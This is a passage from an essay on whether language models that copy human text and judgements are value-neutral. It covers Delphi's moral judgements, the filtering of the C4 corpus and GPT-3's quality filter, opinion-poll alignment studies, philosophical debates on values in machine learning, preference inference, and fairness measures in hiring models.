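A second dispute was about averaging moral judgements. Talat and colleagues recall the statistician Francis Galton's report of a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close. They consider it a category error to treat morality the same way, because an ox has a weight that anyone can check. They also note that hostility to Roma people is a majority view in some parts of Europe. Jiang and colleagues compare moral judgements to guesses at the number of marbles in a jar. They argue that averaging may approach moral truths if there are any, and that if there are none, the average still describes a shared common sense.

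But averaging removes errors only when they fall on both sides of the truth. A prejudice that most of the crowd shares pushes the average in one direction, and adding more people with the same prejudice doesn't correct it. Jiang and colleagues largely concede this, saying that a system built from crowdworkers' judgements inherits their shared biases and that Rawls later added principles of justice to guide the procedure.

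Jiang and colleagues relied on such principles in their own test of Delphi. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities to produce about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, and with 6.1% of those about socio-economic status. When the statements said "should have the right" instead, it disagreed with about 0.2% overall. The researchers then collected corrected answers to some 78,000 queries from the public, many of them about race, gender or other identities. After they added these to the training data, Delphi disagreed with 0.68% of the statements in their original wording.

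Jiang and colleagues counted every disagreement as an error, but a pure record of opinion would be in error only if it misreported the opinion. They could call the outputs biased because they assumed that all these people should have all these rights, and they say openly that their evaluation used prescriptive standards. The assumption is a good one, and it is what Kim and colleagues call an anchor.

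The Delphi team described the project in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). *Apolitical Intelligence?*, an outside audit, compared Delphi's answers to controversial political questions with those of different groups of Americans and found a significant political skew.

### If social practice makes morality

Some philosophers think the gap between fact and value is narrower than this. Conventionalists hold that moral rules, like the rules of a language, exist because people maintain them. Relativists hold that a moral judgement is true or false only relative to some standard, such as that of a particular society. If either view is correct, facts about practice largely settle what is right, and a good copy of the practice might contain most of what a machine needs.

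Even then, the theory has to be a premise in the argument. "People here condemn lying, so lying is wrong here" is valid only if we add the premise that a society's condemnation makes an act wrong there. That premise is a disputed philosophical claim that counting sentences could not establish.

A social rule is also different from a common habit. Most people in an office may eat lunch at one o'clock, but nobody criticizes a colleague who eats at two. If most of them also take stationery home, but all of them criticize anyone who is caught, the office has a rule against taking stationery that most people break. A conventionalist identifies social rules by what people condemn. In a society where few people tell the truth but everyone condemns liars, a conventionalist would therefore say that lying is wrong, and a machine that lied as often as people do would break that society's rules.

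Relativists also have to say whose standard counts. A mix of text from many societies may not match the standard of any of them. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi mainly reflected the expectations of the 21st-century United States. They accept its answers that greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek is normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but they count its answer that this is okay in Qatar as a mistake. They leave it to society to decide whether such systems should follow local beliefs or universal standards.

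Practice also changes, often because people criticise it. Talat and colleagues quote Mill's remark that what everyone believes in one age can seem absurd to the next. If present practice settled what is right, an abolitionist in a slaveholding society would be mistaken by definition. A conventionalist can reply that arguing about the rules is part of the practice. Talat and colleagues would probably agree, since they think ethics develops through debate. They object that a model trained on a fixed set of judgements gives people no way to contest those judgements.

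The gap is narrower for rules that exist so that people all do the same thing, such as how to form a queue. For these, a machine mostly needs to learn the local rule. *NormGym* (2026) tests this ability by having seven language-model agents try to work out 50 norms through interaction. After each of 200 steps, another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores from 1 to 7 how well an agent's stated belief matches the actual norm. The score measures whether the agent has identified the rule, so an agent could get a 7 for accurately describing a cruel one.

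### Meaning, regularity and stereotype

Copying is easiest to justify for the meanings of words, because usage largely determines meaning. A model that uses "nurse" as English speakers do is therefore using it correctly. Resnik gives a reason to doubt that this justification extends to everything else in the text.

The third statement in his example is that a nurse is a healthcare worker. Unlike the facts about the blue work clothes and the dress at the party, this is part of what the word "nurse" means, so anyone who denies it contradicts themselves.

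"Nurse" appears near "hospital" more often than near "theater" because of what nurses are, and near "she" more often than near "he" because of how society has distributed jobs. A model trained to predict the next word learns both patterns because both improve its predictions. But the justification for copying the meanings of words applies only to the first pattern.

Resnik considers the objection that models might discover the distinction for themselves. He admits he has no proof that they don't, but he wants evidence beyond a model's answers to direct questions. He cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models described African Americans favourably when asked about them directly, yet showed prejudice against people who wrote in African American dialect.

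The objection probably has more force than Resnik allows. Large collections of text include dictionaries, which define "nurse" without mentioning sex, and complaints from women doctors whom patients have mistaken for nurses. A model that predicts such passages well must have learned something about the difference between the word's meaning and the stereotype. But it minimises its loss by predicting the complaint in passages where somebody complains and the stereotype in passages where nobody does. Resnik suggests building systems that represent a word's stable meaning separately from what it suggests in context. That would separate the definition of a nurse from the facts about clothes, but someone would still have to explain why a model may use the fact about blue clothing but not the one about the dress.

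### What people do and what they profess

People write down their moral judgements as well as what they do. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, collected 625,000 judgements of 32,000 real-life anecdotes and found that people disagreed about many of them. A model that copies people therefore has access to their standards as well as their conduct. This is a real answer to critics who think that it can learn only bad habits, although people's standards and conduct often conflict.

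The experiments that Vitali and Banaji revisited show such a conflict. The participants used the sex ratios of the professions to estimate who was the doctor, then called someone else unfair for doing the same. A model that copies their estimates will lean towards the man, even though copying their verdicts would mean calling that lean unfair. It can do both in different passages, but it has to give one answer when a user asks which of two people is probably the surgeon.

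Suppose nine out of ten market traders leave some cash sales off their tax returns, and nine out of ten also tell an interviewer that everyone should declare everything. A model that copies traders will leave out some sales when it completes a return, but will say yes when asked whether traders should declare all their income. Both outputs copy the traders accurately, and the data don't show which one the model should follow when a trader asks it to prepare a return. A base model will continue in whichever way best fits the wording of the request, so the choice may depend on whether the trader sounds like someone filling in a form or someone writing to an advice column.

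Professed values look like a better guide than behaviour because people offer them as standards, but they have faults too. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that people invent justifications after the fact and judge an act more harshly when they dislike its outcome. A faithful copy of moral talk would include these habits. Delphi's developers trained it on professed judgements and still had to correct for prejudice. Methods that infer people's preferences from their behaviour have to deal with cheating, such as on taxes.

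### Judging facts and judging violations

The judgements people state also depend on the question they are asked. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this with four invented codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in flats and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected answers from 20 people about each of 2,000 images or short texts, under each of two conditions.

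In the descriptive condition, participants said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code. The researchers then applied the code themselves, counting a violation if a participant had reported any of the features. In the normative condition, participants read the code and said whether the item violated it, and then which features justified their answer. The two methods should give the same result, because the code depends only on the features.

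On average, the share of participants whose answers implied a violation differed between the conditions by about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and by about 20 for meals and pets. It was usually higher in the descriptive condition. The difference was statistically significant for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, and for 63% of the meals that people disagreed about most.

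Participants in the normative condition knew what the code was for, so they might simply have understood the features differently. Balagopalan and colleagues tested this by telling a third group the purpose, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, but asking only about the features. This group's answers still differed significantly from the direct verdicts.

The difference carried over to models. Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each set of answers and tested them against the direct verdicts. Those trained on the descriptive answers were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. Accuracy fell by about as much as it did when 20 to 40% of the training labels were corrupted. For example, 12 of 20 people might call a medium-sized dog in a photograph large, while only eight of another 20 say that it breaks a rule against large dogs.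 A model that follows the majority of the first group would ban the dog, and one that follows the majority of the second would let it stay.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer could hurt somebody. Calling a dog large harms nobody, but finding a violation may lead to its owner losing their home. If so, the two groups of participants were answering different questions, and neither was necessarily mistaken.

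The bridge premise in this experiment was explicit, since the code defined exactly which facts made a violation. Even so, applying the code to the facts people reported did not reproduce the verdicts people gave. A developer who wants a model to judge as people do should therefore ask people for judgements. Balagopalan and colleagues measure accuracy against the direct verdicts, which suits an organisation that wants to automate the decisions its staff already make, but doesn't show that these more lenient verdicts are right. A school worried about its pupils' teeth might have good reason to prefer the stricter count of sugary meals.

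## The choices that copying requires

The first premise of the argument from copying is that the model reproduces what people write without choosing among it. This is nearly true during training, because the loss function applies the same formula to every sentence. But somebody has to assemble the training text.

### From the web to a training set

One well-documented collection is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, which Google researchers made from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced C4, lists their cleaning rules. They dropped every page with a curly bracket, because curly brackets are common in code and rare in other writing. They also dropped pages that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be English, and any page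 containing a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words", which was first made to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines both C4 and the text its makers removed. The English part of the snapshot held 1.1 billion documents and 1.4 trillion tokens (roughly, words). C4 contains 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens, about a ninth of that text. The word list alone removed 30 million documents.

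Many of those documents were not obscene. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual, while others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. When the researchers read a sample of the removed pages, they found nothing offensive or sexual in 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay".

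The list also removed some kinds of English far more often than others. Dodge and colleagues identified dialects with a tool trained on 60 million tweets. The list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. In the finished corpus, only 0.07% of documents were in African American English. These are estimates, since a tool trained on tweets may misjudge longer pages. The list explains only part of the shortage, because the share would still have been only about 0.11% without it, based on the published figures.

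This can happen without anyone intending it. The rule treats every page alike, so a debate on marriage law and a pornographic story both fail it if they contain the same blocked word. The rule was meant to keep offensive language out of C4, which is a reasonable aim but still a judgement about what a model ought to learn from.

Keeping everything would still be a choice, because a model trained on the raw archive would copy its contents in proportion. Much of the web is repeated boilerplate, such as privacy policies, and much of the rest is code, pornography or hate speech. The archive also represents English speakers unevenly. Dodge and colleagues traced 175,000 pages from C4 and found that 51.3% were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, though both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Hosting location is only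 a rough guide to where an author lives, because many websites rent space abroad, but that seems unlikely to explain gaps this large.

Some of the text that a model learns to copy was produced by translation software rather than by people. The website that contributed most to C4 was Google's patent archive, which uses software to translate foreign patents into English. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require filings in a language other than English, although applicants may have supplied some of the English versions.

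A developer's choice of sources can change the associations that a model learns. Dodge and colleagues counted words with a positive or negative tone in C4 paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" or "Arab". Of these words, 73.2% were positive for "Jewish" and 65.7% for "Arab", a gap of 7.5 points. The gap was 4.5 points in C4's articles from the *New York Times*, and there was none in its articles from Al Jazeera. A question-answering model whose training had included C4 showed the same bias against Arabs. Dodge and colleagues did not train models on different mixtures of sources, so they did not establish that the text caused this bias. Still, a model that copied Al Jazeera perfectly would have different associations from one that perfectly copied all of C4.

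### Which writing counts as good

Developers also decide how much weight to give each source. According to Dodge and colleagues, the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, was 60% filtered Common Crawl, 22% web pages from the WebText2 collection, 8% from each of two collections of books, and 3% English Wikipedia. These percentages affect what an exact copy looks like. Suppose news sites call doctors "he" in 80% of sentences and discussion forums do so in 50%. A mixture of 60% news and 40% forums gives 68%, and the reverse mixture gives 62%. A model can match either mixture exactly, and the sentences don't show which mixture is right.

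To filter Common Crawl for GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier, a small program that told ordinary web pages from texts OpenAI treated as good: Wikipedia, books, and pages that users of the forum Reddit had shared and liked. Pages that resembled these texts were more likely to be kept. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description and tested whose writing it scored highly. They needed texts on similar subjects by many kinds of author, so they collected 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They used public records to find the size of each school and the wealth and education of its neighbourhood.

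Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated places scored higher. In an analysis of 968 schools that separated these factors, the average score was about one percentage point higher where local house prices were double, where the school was four times as large, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. Each effect is small, and together the factors explained only about 14% of the variation between schools. But the factors tend to occur together, so the gap between a wealthy suburb and a poor rural district is larger than any single effect.

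Subject and style mattered much more than neighbourhood. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered an article's score by about five points. The filter therefore tends to discard texts such as a pupil's first-person review of the school canteen.

The filter measured how closely a text resembled reference texts that OpenAI had picked. Gururangan and colleagues compared its scores with other standards of quality, to test whether it favoured better-funded schools because their writing was better. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets received similar scores. In 12,100 essays from an English-language examination, the question that a candidate answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' mark did. Poetry and plays that had won Pulitzer Prizes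 scored below amateur fan fiction.

These reference texts have their own slant. Gururangan and colleagues studied a public reconstruction of the Reddit-based collection and found that 1% of its websites supplied 75% of its documents, with British and American news outlets at the top. Reddit users' votes also helped decide what counted as good writing for GPT-3. In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were men, and 43% called themselves liberal, compared with 19% conservative.

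Both studies concern filters from around 2020, and training sets have grown since. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes Nemotron-CC, a 2025 corpus of 7 trillion tokens, about 45 times the size of C4. The same paper still cites C4's skew towards Wikipedia, patents and American news, and notes that many languages in C4's multilingual version have little text, most of it noisier than the English. A larger corpus can include more of everyone's writing, but someone still has to choose the filters and the proportions.

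### What people don't write down

Even a complete archive of human writing would be a poor record of human behaviour, because people mostly write about what seems worth mentioning. Linguists and computer scientists call this reporting bias. Suppose a city's buses make 10,000 journeys and 100 of them are late. Passengers post complaints about one late journey in five and mention one punctual journey in a thousand. That makes 20 posts about late journeys and roughly 10 about punctual ones. A model that copies the posts exactly will describe two journeys in three as late, when only one in a hundred was.

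The same thing happens in descriptions of people. A writer who specifies "male midwife" often does so because readers would otherwise assume a woman, and "female midwife" seems hardly worth saying. Someone who counted only these two phrases could easily conclude that most midwives are men.

Some text also corrects the distortions in other text. Bus companies publish punctuality figures, and a model trained on them may answer correctly when a user asks how many buses run late. The same model may still make the bus late whenever it writes a story about a commuter. Each output is faithful to the kind of writing it imitates.

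A model trained to copy text learns how people write about the world, which can differ from how the world is. If it calls doctors "he" 70% of the time because writers did in its training text, the actual share of men among doctors could be higher or lower. This weakens the common defence that such models only show the world as it is. A defender can say instead that the model only copies writing, but then can't answer a complaint about the writing by pointing to the facts.

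### Whose opinions the model matches

Copying what people think from text is harder than copying what they write, because some people write a great deal and others almost nothing. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared models with opinion polls, which are designed to represent everyone. They gave 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all long since superseded. For each question, they compared the probability that the model assigned to each answer with the share of people who chose it.

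Their score takes account of how far apart the answers are. For a question with *N* answers on a scale,

score = 1 − W/(N − 1)

Here *W* is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement of probability along the scale needed to turn the model's distribution into the people's. Suppose everyone picks "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that puts all its probability one step away, on "a fair amount", scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A model that puts it all on "not at all", three steps away, scores 0.

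On most topics, the models' answers were about as close to the American public's as Democrats' answers on climate change are to Republicans'. The four base models came closest to self-described moderates, and three of them were slightly closer to conservatives than to liberals. The most heavily post-trained model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, was closest to liberals, with a similarity score of 0.721, and furthest from the very conservative, with 0.661. It often gave nearly all its probability to a single answer, such as over 99% to approving of Joe Biden. Every model matched some groups badly, including widowed people and those over 65. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group improved the match only modestly.

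The base models' scores should be read with some caution. The small early model ada scored higher than its much larger relative davinci with all five ideological groups, which would be odd if the score measured only how well a model had learned people's opinions. Part of the explanation may be that a model can score well by spreading its probability evenly across the answers. If people split 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent across four answers, a model that gives each answer 25 per cent has a distance of 0.5 and scores 0.83, although it has learned nothing about them. By comparison, none of the nine models averaged more than 0.822 with any ideological group.

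The change after post-training is easier to interpret, because text-davinci-003 gave confident answers that favoured particular groups. The company had chosen who rated the answers and what instructions they followed. Santurkar and colleagues warn developers against using their score as a target, and they do not conclude that a model should match the public exactly. A model that matched the public on every question would also repeat the public's prejudices.

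### Many patterns fit the same text

The choices so far have concerned the data, but Johnson (2024) argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that the learning itself also involves values. In her view, even a superhuman engineer, free of prejudice and commercial pressure, could not build a value-free system for use in the real world.

Her first argument starts from underdetermination, the fact that any finite body of evidence fits more than one general conclusion. Suppose a text refers to doctors as "he" in 70% of sentences and nurses as "he" in 10%, and never gives a radiographer's sex. A model that treats radiographers like doctors and one that treats them like nurses would have the same loss on the text, because it contains no sentence on which they differ. The choice between them has to depend on something besides the data. Johnson calls the principles that settle such choices canons of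 inference. They include the assumption that the future will resemble the past, and the settings that engineers build into a learning program.

Many scientists would answer that the canons should be purely epistemic, meaning they should serve only truth and knowledge. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn gave a well-known list: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Under the value-free ideal in science, scientists may use these canons in inference but should keep moral and political values out of it.

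Johnson replies with the philosopher Helen Longino's argument that nobody can separate the two kinds of value cleanly. On this argument, choosing between consistency with accepted theories and novelty is partly a political decision, even though consistency sounds purely epistemic. If the accepted theories have ignored women, requiring new theories to fit them preserves the omission, so someone who wants to end it has reason to value novelty instead. Simplicity raises a similar problem. American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992 after trials that did not allow for differences between male and female metabolism, and doctors prescribed the same dose to both sexes. Assuming that one dose would suit everyone was simpler, and the dose was right for men. But some twenty years later, research showed that women had been taking nearly twice the dose they should, and some were unfit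 to drive the next morning.

The Ambien case shows that a decision about which differences to look for can harm one group much more than another, even when everyone involved thinks the decision is technical. It does not quite show that simplicity is a political value, because the assumption that men and women clear the drug at the same rate was false, and a researcher who cared only about accuracy would have had reason to test it.

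### How much error to accept

Her second argument concerns inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when a conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists must decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Johnson's example, engineers build a program that recognises human shapes. People can tolerate 70% accuracy if the program switches on office lights, but the same accuracy in a self-driving car would kill pedestrians. The engineers can't determine how many errors are acceptable just by measuring how often the program errs.

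Someone also has to decide how to distribute a model's errors between groups of people. Johnson discusses COMPAS, a program that American judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend almost twice as often as white defendants. Computer scientists then proved that a program's scores generally can't mean the same thing for two groups and also produce each kind of error equally often in both.

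An invented example shows why. Each of two groups has 100 defendants, and in both groups 60% of those whom the program labels "high risk" reoffend, as do 10% of those it labels "low risk". In the first group, 50 people reoffend. The program must then have labelled 80 people high risk, including 32 of the 50 who did not reoffend, or 64%. In the second group, 20 people reoffend, so the program must have labelled 20 people high risk, including 8 of the 80 who did not reoffend, or 10%. Each label corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups, but people who do not reoffend are more than six times as likely to be labelled high risk if they are in the first group. The developer could equalise these rates only by letting the same label correspond to different reoffending rates in the two groups.

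Defenders of the value-free ideal can turn to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who suggested in the 1950s that scientists could assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave other people to accept or reject them. A base model does this when it gives "he" a probability of 0.7. Rudner had already objected that announcing a probability means accepting a claim about how confident to be, and that this claim can also be mistaken. Johnson grants Jeffrey's point for the sake of argument, because most systems in use go on to make a classification or a decision.

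Chatbots also require a choice, because they have to produce words. Suppose that 90% of the text about a medicine gives the right dose and 10% gives a dangerous one. A model that assigns these answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has copied the text perfectly. If the program that runs the model picks answers in proportion to those probabilities, about one user in ten will read the dangerous dose. Whoever releases the system in this form has accepted that error rate, whether or not they thought about it.

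The loss function also determines how heavily each mistake is penalised. Cross-entropy gives the same penalty for assigning a low probability to the right dose of a medicine as for assigning an equally low probability to the right spelling of "colour". This makes sense for measuring how well a model predicts text, but it doesn't reflect how much each mistake matters to patients.

### Choices made for the sake of accuracy

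Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning*, a draft from December 2025, disputes the first of these arguments. He agrees that data alone never settle what a program should learn, but argues that moral or political values need not settle the rest, because beliefs about the subject can.

His example is a program that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. Their network used the same small detectors on every part of the image, since a feature that helps to identify a digit in one corner will probably help in another. Reusing the detectors restricted what the program could learn, so it was a canon in Johnson's sense. The engineers adopted this restriction to make the program more accurate, and they based it on a belief about images that is either true or false.

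Sterkenburg separates such assumptions, which are specific to one subject, from general rules for learning. Under one such rule, a program chooses, from a fixed set of candidate patterns, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. Statisticians can prove that if the set is limited enough and the examples are numerous enough, the chosen pattern will very probably do almost as well on new cases as the best pattern in the set. The proof assumes that old and new cases come independently from the same source. The guarantee fails without some such limit on the set, which gives engineers a reason unrelated to taste or politics to keep it simple. Other theorems show that no set of candidates works for every possible problem, so engineers always need some assumption about the problem they are working on.

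He also answers the appeal to Hume, who argued that nothing ultimately justifies inferring unobserved cases from observed ones. If Hume was right, the engineers' assumptions about images have no ultimate justification, but moral values do not provide one either. If they did, they would solve Hume's problem.

These replies are convincing for the digit reader. They also help with the radiographers, since one model's guess about them will be closer to actual usage than the other's, and an engineer can look for evidence about which. Preferring the more accurate guess doesn't by itself favour men or women.

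Sterkenburg nevertheless concedes that some choices without a purely epistemic reason are unavoidable in practice. LeCun's team, for example, could not train the network directly on its number of mistakes, because that measure doesn't change smoothly as the parameters change. They used the average squared error instead, which was convenient but not the only defensible option. They also had to pick starting values for the parameters, and somebody had to judge that the postcodes they trained on, from mail that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, were representative enough. Sterkenburg leaves open whether mere convenience counts as a value in the sense that worries Johnson. He also doubts that anyone can neatly separate the design of a learning program from earlier decisions about what problem it should solve. He doesn't try to answer the argument from inductive risk, which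 he says is generally considered the strongest one.

Both philosophers think that engineers must choose, and Sterkenburg's only objection is that some of the choices aim at accuracy. If he is right, a defender of copying could replace the first premise with the weaker claim that developers choose only what makes the copy more accurate. The word list used to filter C4 does not meet even this standard, because its purpose was to make the corpus less offensive, and it made the corpus a less accurate copy of the web.

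### Inferring what people want

Because people make mistakes, some researchers would prefer machines that work out what people are trying to achieve and help them achieve it, rather than copy what they do. The usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, uses a record of behaviour to estimate a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. These researchers hope to learn people's goals from observation, so that no developer has to specify them.

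*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that observation alone can't establish what a person wants. A chess player who loses every game may want to win but be bad at chess, or she may be losing on purpose. If she would make the same moves in either case, a record of her games can't show which is true.

They describe a person with three elements. The reward function *R* represents what she wants. The planner *p* represents how she gets from wanting to acting, with all her skills and blind spots. The policy *π* is what she does in every situation. An explanation of her behaviour is a pair of planner and reward that produces the policy:

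p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for any policy *π* and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output *π*. Every goal is therefore compatible with everything the player does. Watching more games won't help to identify the player's goal, since the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the player would do in every position.

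Results of this kind are common in the theory of learning, and the usual remedy is Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. The more surprising part of the paper is its argument that this remedy fails. Let *R* be the desire to win and *p* the player's clumsy way of pursuing it. Now define a reversed planner, −p, which takes any reward, flips its sign and then does what *p* would do with the result. If we give the reversed planner the desire to lose, −R, the two reversals cancel:

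−p(−R) = p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The explanation that she wants to lose needs only a couple more minus signs than the explanation that she wants to win, so it is almost as simple. Other explanations are simpler than both. In one, she wants nothing and just makes these moves. In another, her reward is 1 for each move she makes and 0 for any other, so she wanted to make every blunder. A realistic description of a person, with ordinary aims and human failings, needs a longer program than either of these.

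This part of the result is less secure than the first theorem because the length of a program depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the realistic description is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and claim only that the result holds for reasonable languages, but nobody has managed to define "reasonable" here.

Her friends can tell that she wants to win. She groans when she loses her queen, pays for lessons and says that she wants to win. A player who wanted to lose without anyone noticing would do the same, but her friends rule this out because they assume that people usually mean what they say about their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. They point out that people must already share many such assumptions, because they often agree about who is behaving irrationally. The theorem does not rule out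 a machine learning what people want once a developer has built in some of these assumptions.

Existing methods build in an assumption about how people make mistakes. The most common one is that people choose better actions more often than worse ones and that their mistakes are random. This works for a player who occasionally overlooks a threat. But if she falls into the same trap in every game, the method will tend to count her mistake as a preference.

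Hardly anyone would dispute that chess players want to win, but it is harder to agree on what a man who bets half his wages every Friday wants. He may want to save but be unable to resist the betting shop, or he may enjoy betting and think it worth the money. He may give either explanation himself, depending on whether he has just lost. A budgeting assistant that treats the bets as mistakes will try to stop him, while one that treats them as his preference will set the money aside for Friday. His betting slips are consistent with both explanations, so the developer has to decide whether to treat him as weak-willed.

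## Existing practice as the starting point

Even if a developer could avoid all of these choices and train a model on a complete record of what people do, the second premise of the argument from copying, that reproducing what exists favours nobody, would still need a defence. Much of its appeal comes from the idea that people must justify changing a pattern but not leaving it alone. American lawyers have debated this idea for decades in discussing Lochner v. New York, a case about a law limiting bakers' working hours.

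### The market as a baseline

New York's Bakeshop Act of 1895 stopped bakeries from employing anyone for more than 10 hours a day or 60 hours a week. As Reason's *Lochner and Liberty* recounts, the US Supreme Court struck down these limits by five votes to four in *Lochner v. New York* (1905), holding that they violated the freedom to make contracts.

In "Lochner's Legacy" (1987), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the judges' main error in the Lochner decision was to mistake the market under the common law for a part of nature and use it as the baseline for judging what the state did (as summarised in Bernstein 2003, *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*). The common law is the body of rules on property, contracts and injuries that judges, rather than legislatures, developed. Other critics of the decision often accuse the judges of activism.

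The hours a baker worked depended on his bargaining power and the owner's, which in turn depended on who owned the ovens, which agreements the courts would enforce and how workers could lawfully put pressure on an employer. Different rules would have produced different hours, so the state had helped shape the bargain long before the legislature set a limit. A judge who counts the limit as interference, but not the rules behind the longer hours, has chosen those rules as the baseline.

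Scholars still disagree about what went wrong in *Lochner*, and Sunstein has said that his article was not a work of legal history. His point about baselines can hold without the history. It shows that opponents of the limit on hours needed an argument for the existing arrangement as much as supporters needed one for the change, but not that the limit was a good law.

The 0.7 probability that a model gives to "he" for doctors partly reflects past discrimination, including medical schools' refusal to admit women. Yet people often call a developer political if she lowers that probability, but not if she leaves it unchanged. This is similar to how Sunstein thought the judges reasoned about bakeries.

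The comparison is inexact. The state made and enforced the rules behind the bakers' hours, so it could hardly deny responsibility for the result. A developer who trains a model on old records did not make the decisions in them, and can fairly say that other people produced the pattern. But she does decide how a new system will treat people who aren't in those records.

### Two hundred applicants

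At an invented company, 100 men and 100 women apply for the same kind of job over several years, and the two groups are equally qualified. The managers hire 60 of the men and 30 of the women. The company then trains a model, which learns to predict these decisions perfectly from the application forms.

The engineers then test the model for bias by comparing its errors for men and women. They count how often it rejects someone the managers hired and how often it accepts someone the managers turned down. It makes neither error for either group, so it passes. If 200 similar people apply next year, it will select 60 of the men and 30 of the women.

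A less accurate copy can also pass. The table compares the perfect copy with two other models. One is a copy that gets one decision in ten wrong. The other fills the same 90 places with 45 men and 45 women, but otherwise follows the managers' choices as closely as possible.

| Model | Men selected | Women selected | Managers' hires rejected (men / women) | Managers' rejections accepted (men / women) |
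|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy | 60 | 30 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Copy with errors | 58 | 34 | 10% / 10% | 10% / 10% |
| Even selection | 45 | 45 | 25% / 0% | 0% / 21% |

The copy with errors passes the test because it errs equally often for both sexes. The model that selects evenly fails, although its selection rates are those expected of managers who ignored sex. The test uses the managers' decisions as the correct answers, so selecting each of the 15 extra women counts as a mistake.

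In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call a fairness measure bias-preserving if a model that predicts its training labels (the recorded answers) without error always satisfies it, and bias-transforming if such a model can fail it. They classified 20 measures from a 2018 review and counted 13 as bias-preserving, though two of the 13 qualify only if the model can predict perfectly without directly using a protected characteristic such as sex. The proof from the COMPAS dispute that a program generally can't equalise everything at once does not apply to perfect models. A model that copies the managers perfectly therefore satisfies all the measures that compare errors.

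One of these measures, equalised odds, has a short definition:

Ŷ ⊥ A | Y

Here Ŷ is the model's decision, A is the applicant's sex and Y is the managers' decision. The formula means that once we know the managers' decision, knowing the applicant's sex doesn't help us predict the model's. The model must select the same share of men as of women among the people the managers hired, and likewise among those they rejected. A gap between men's and women's overall selection rates is acceptable if the managers' decisions account for it.

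The company could replace Y with another variable, such as years of experience, but would then have to explain why experience excuses a gap. Wachter and colleagues object that, under equalised odds, past decisions excuse a gap without anyone giving a reason.

Demographic parity, the simplest bias-transforming measure, requires equal selection rates, so the perfect copy fails it. In EU law, a gap like the company's can be evidence of indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. The employer must then justify the practice. Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-transforming measures because they think this law is meant to reduce existing inequality as well as prevent new discrimination. They acknowledge that readers who see no problem in existing inequality can reject their conclusion.

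A model should preserve some differences between groups. Far more women than men have breast cancer, so if a program that looks for it in scans had to satisfy demographic parity, diagnosing both sexes at the same rate, it would have to diagnose healthy men or miss women who are ill. A hospital wants the program to be equally reliable for both sexes, which it can check by comparing the program's errors against biopsy results. This comparison makes sense because a biopsy records a fact about the patient, whereas a hiring decision records what a manager did, which may not reflect a fact about the applicant.

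### What the records measure

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace many disputes about fair algorithms to unstated beliefs about how records relate to people. They describe a decision using three "spaces". The construct space contains the qualities that ought to determine the decision, such as a student's perseverance. The observed space contains what a university can measure, such as the student's score on a perseverance questionnaire. The decision space contains the possible outcomes, such as admission or rejection.

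Nobody can observe the construct space, so anyone who designs a fair procedure has to assume something about it. One assumption, called "what you see is what you get", is that the measured distance between any two people is close to the true distance.

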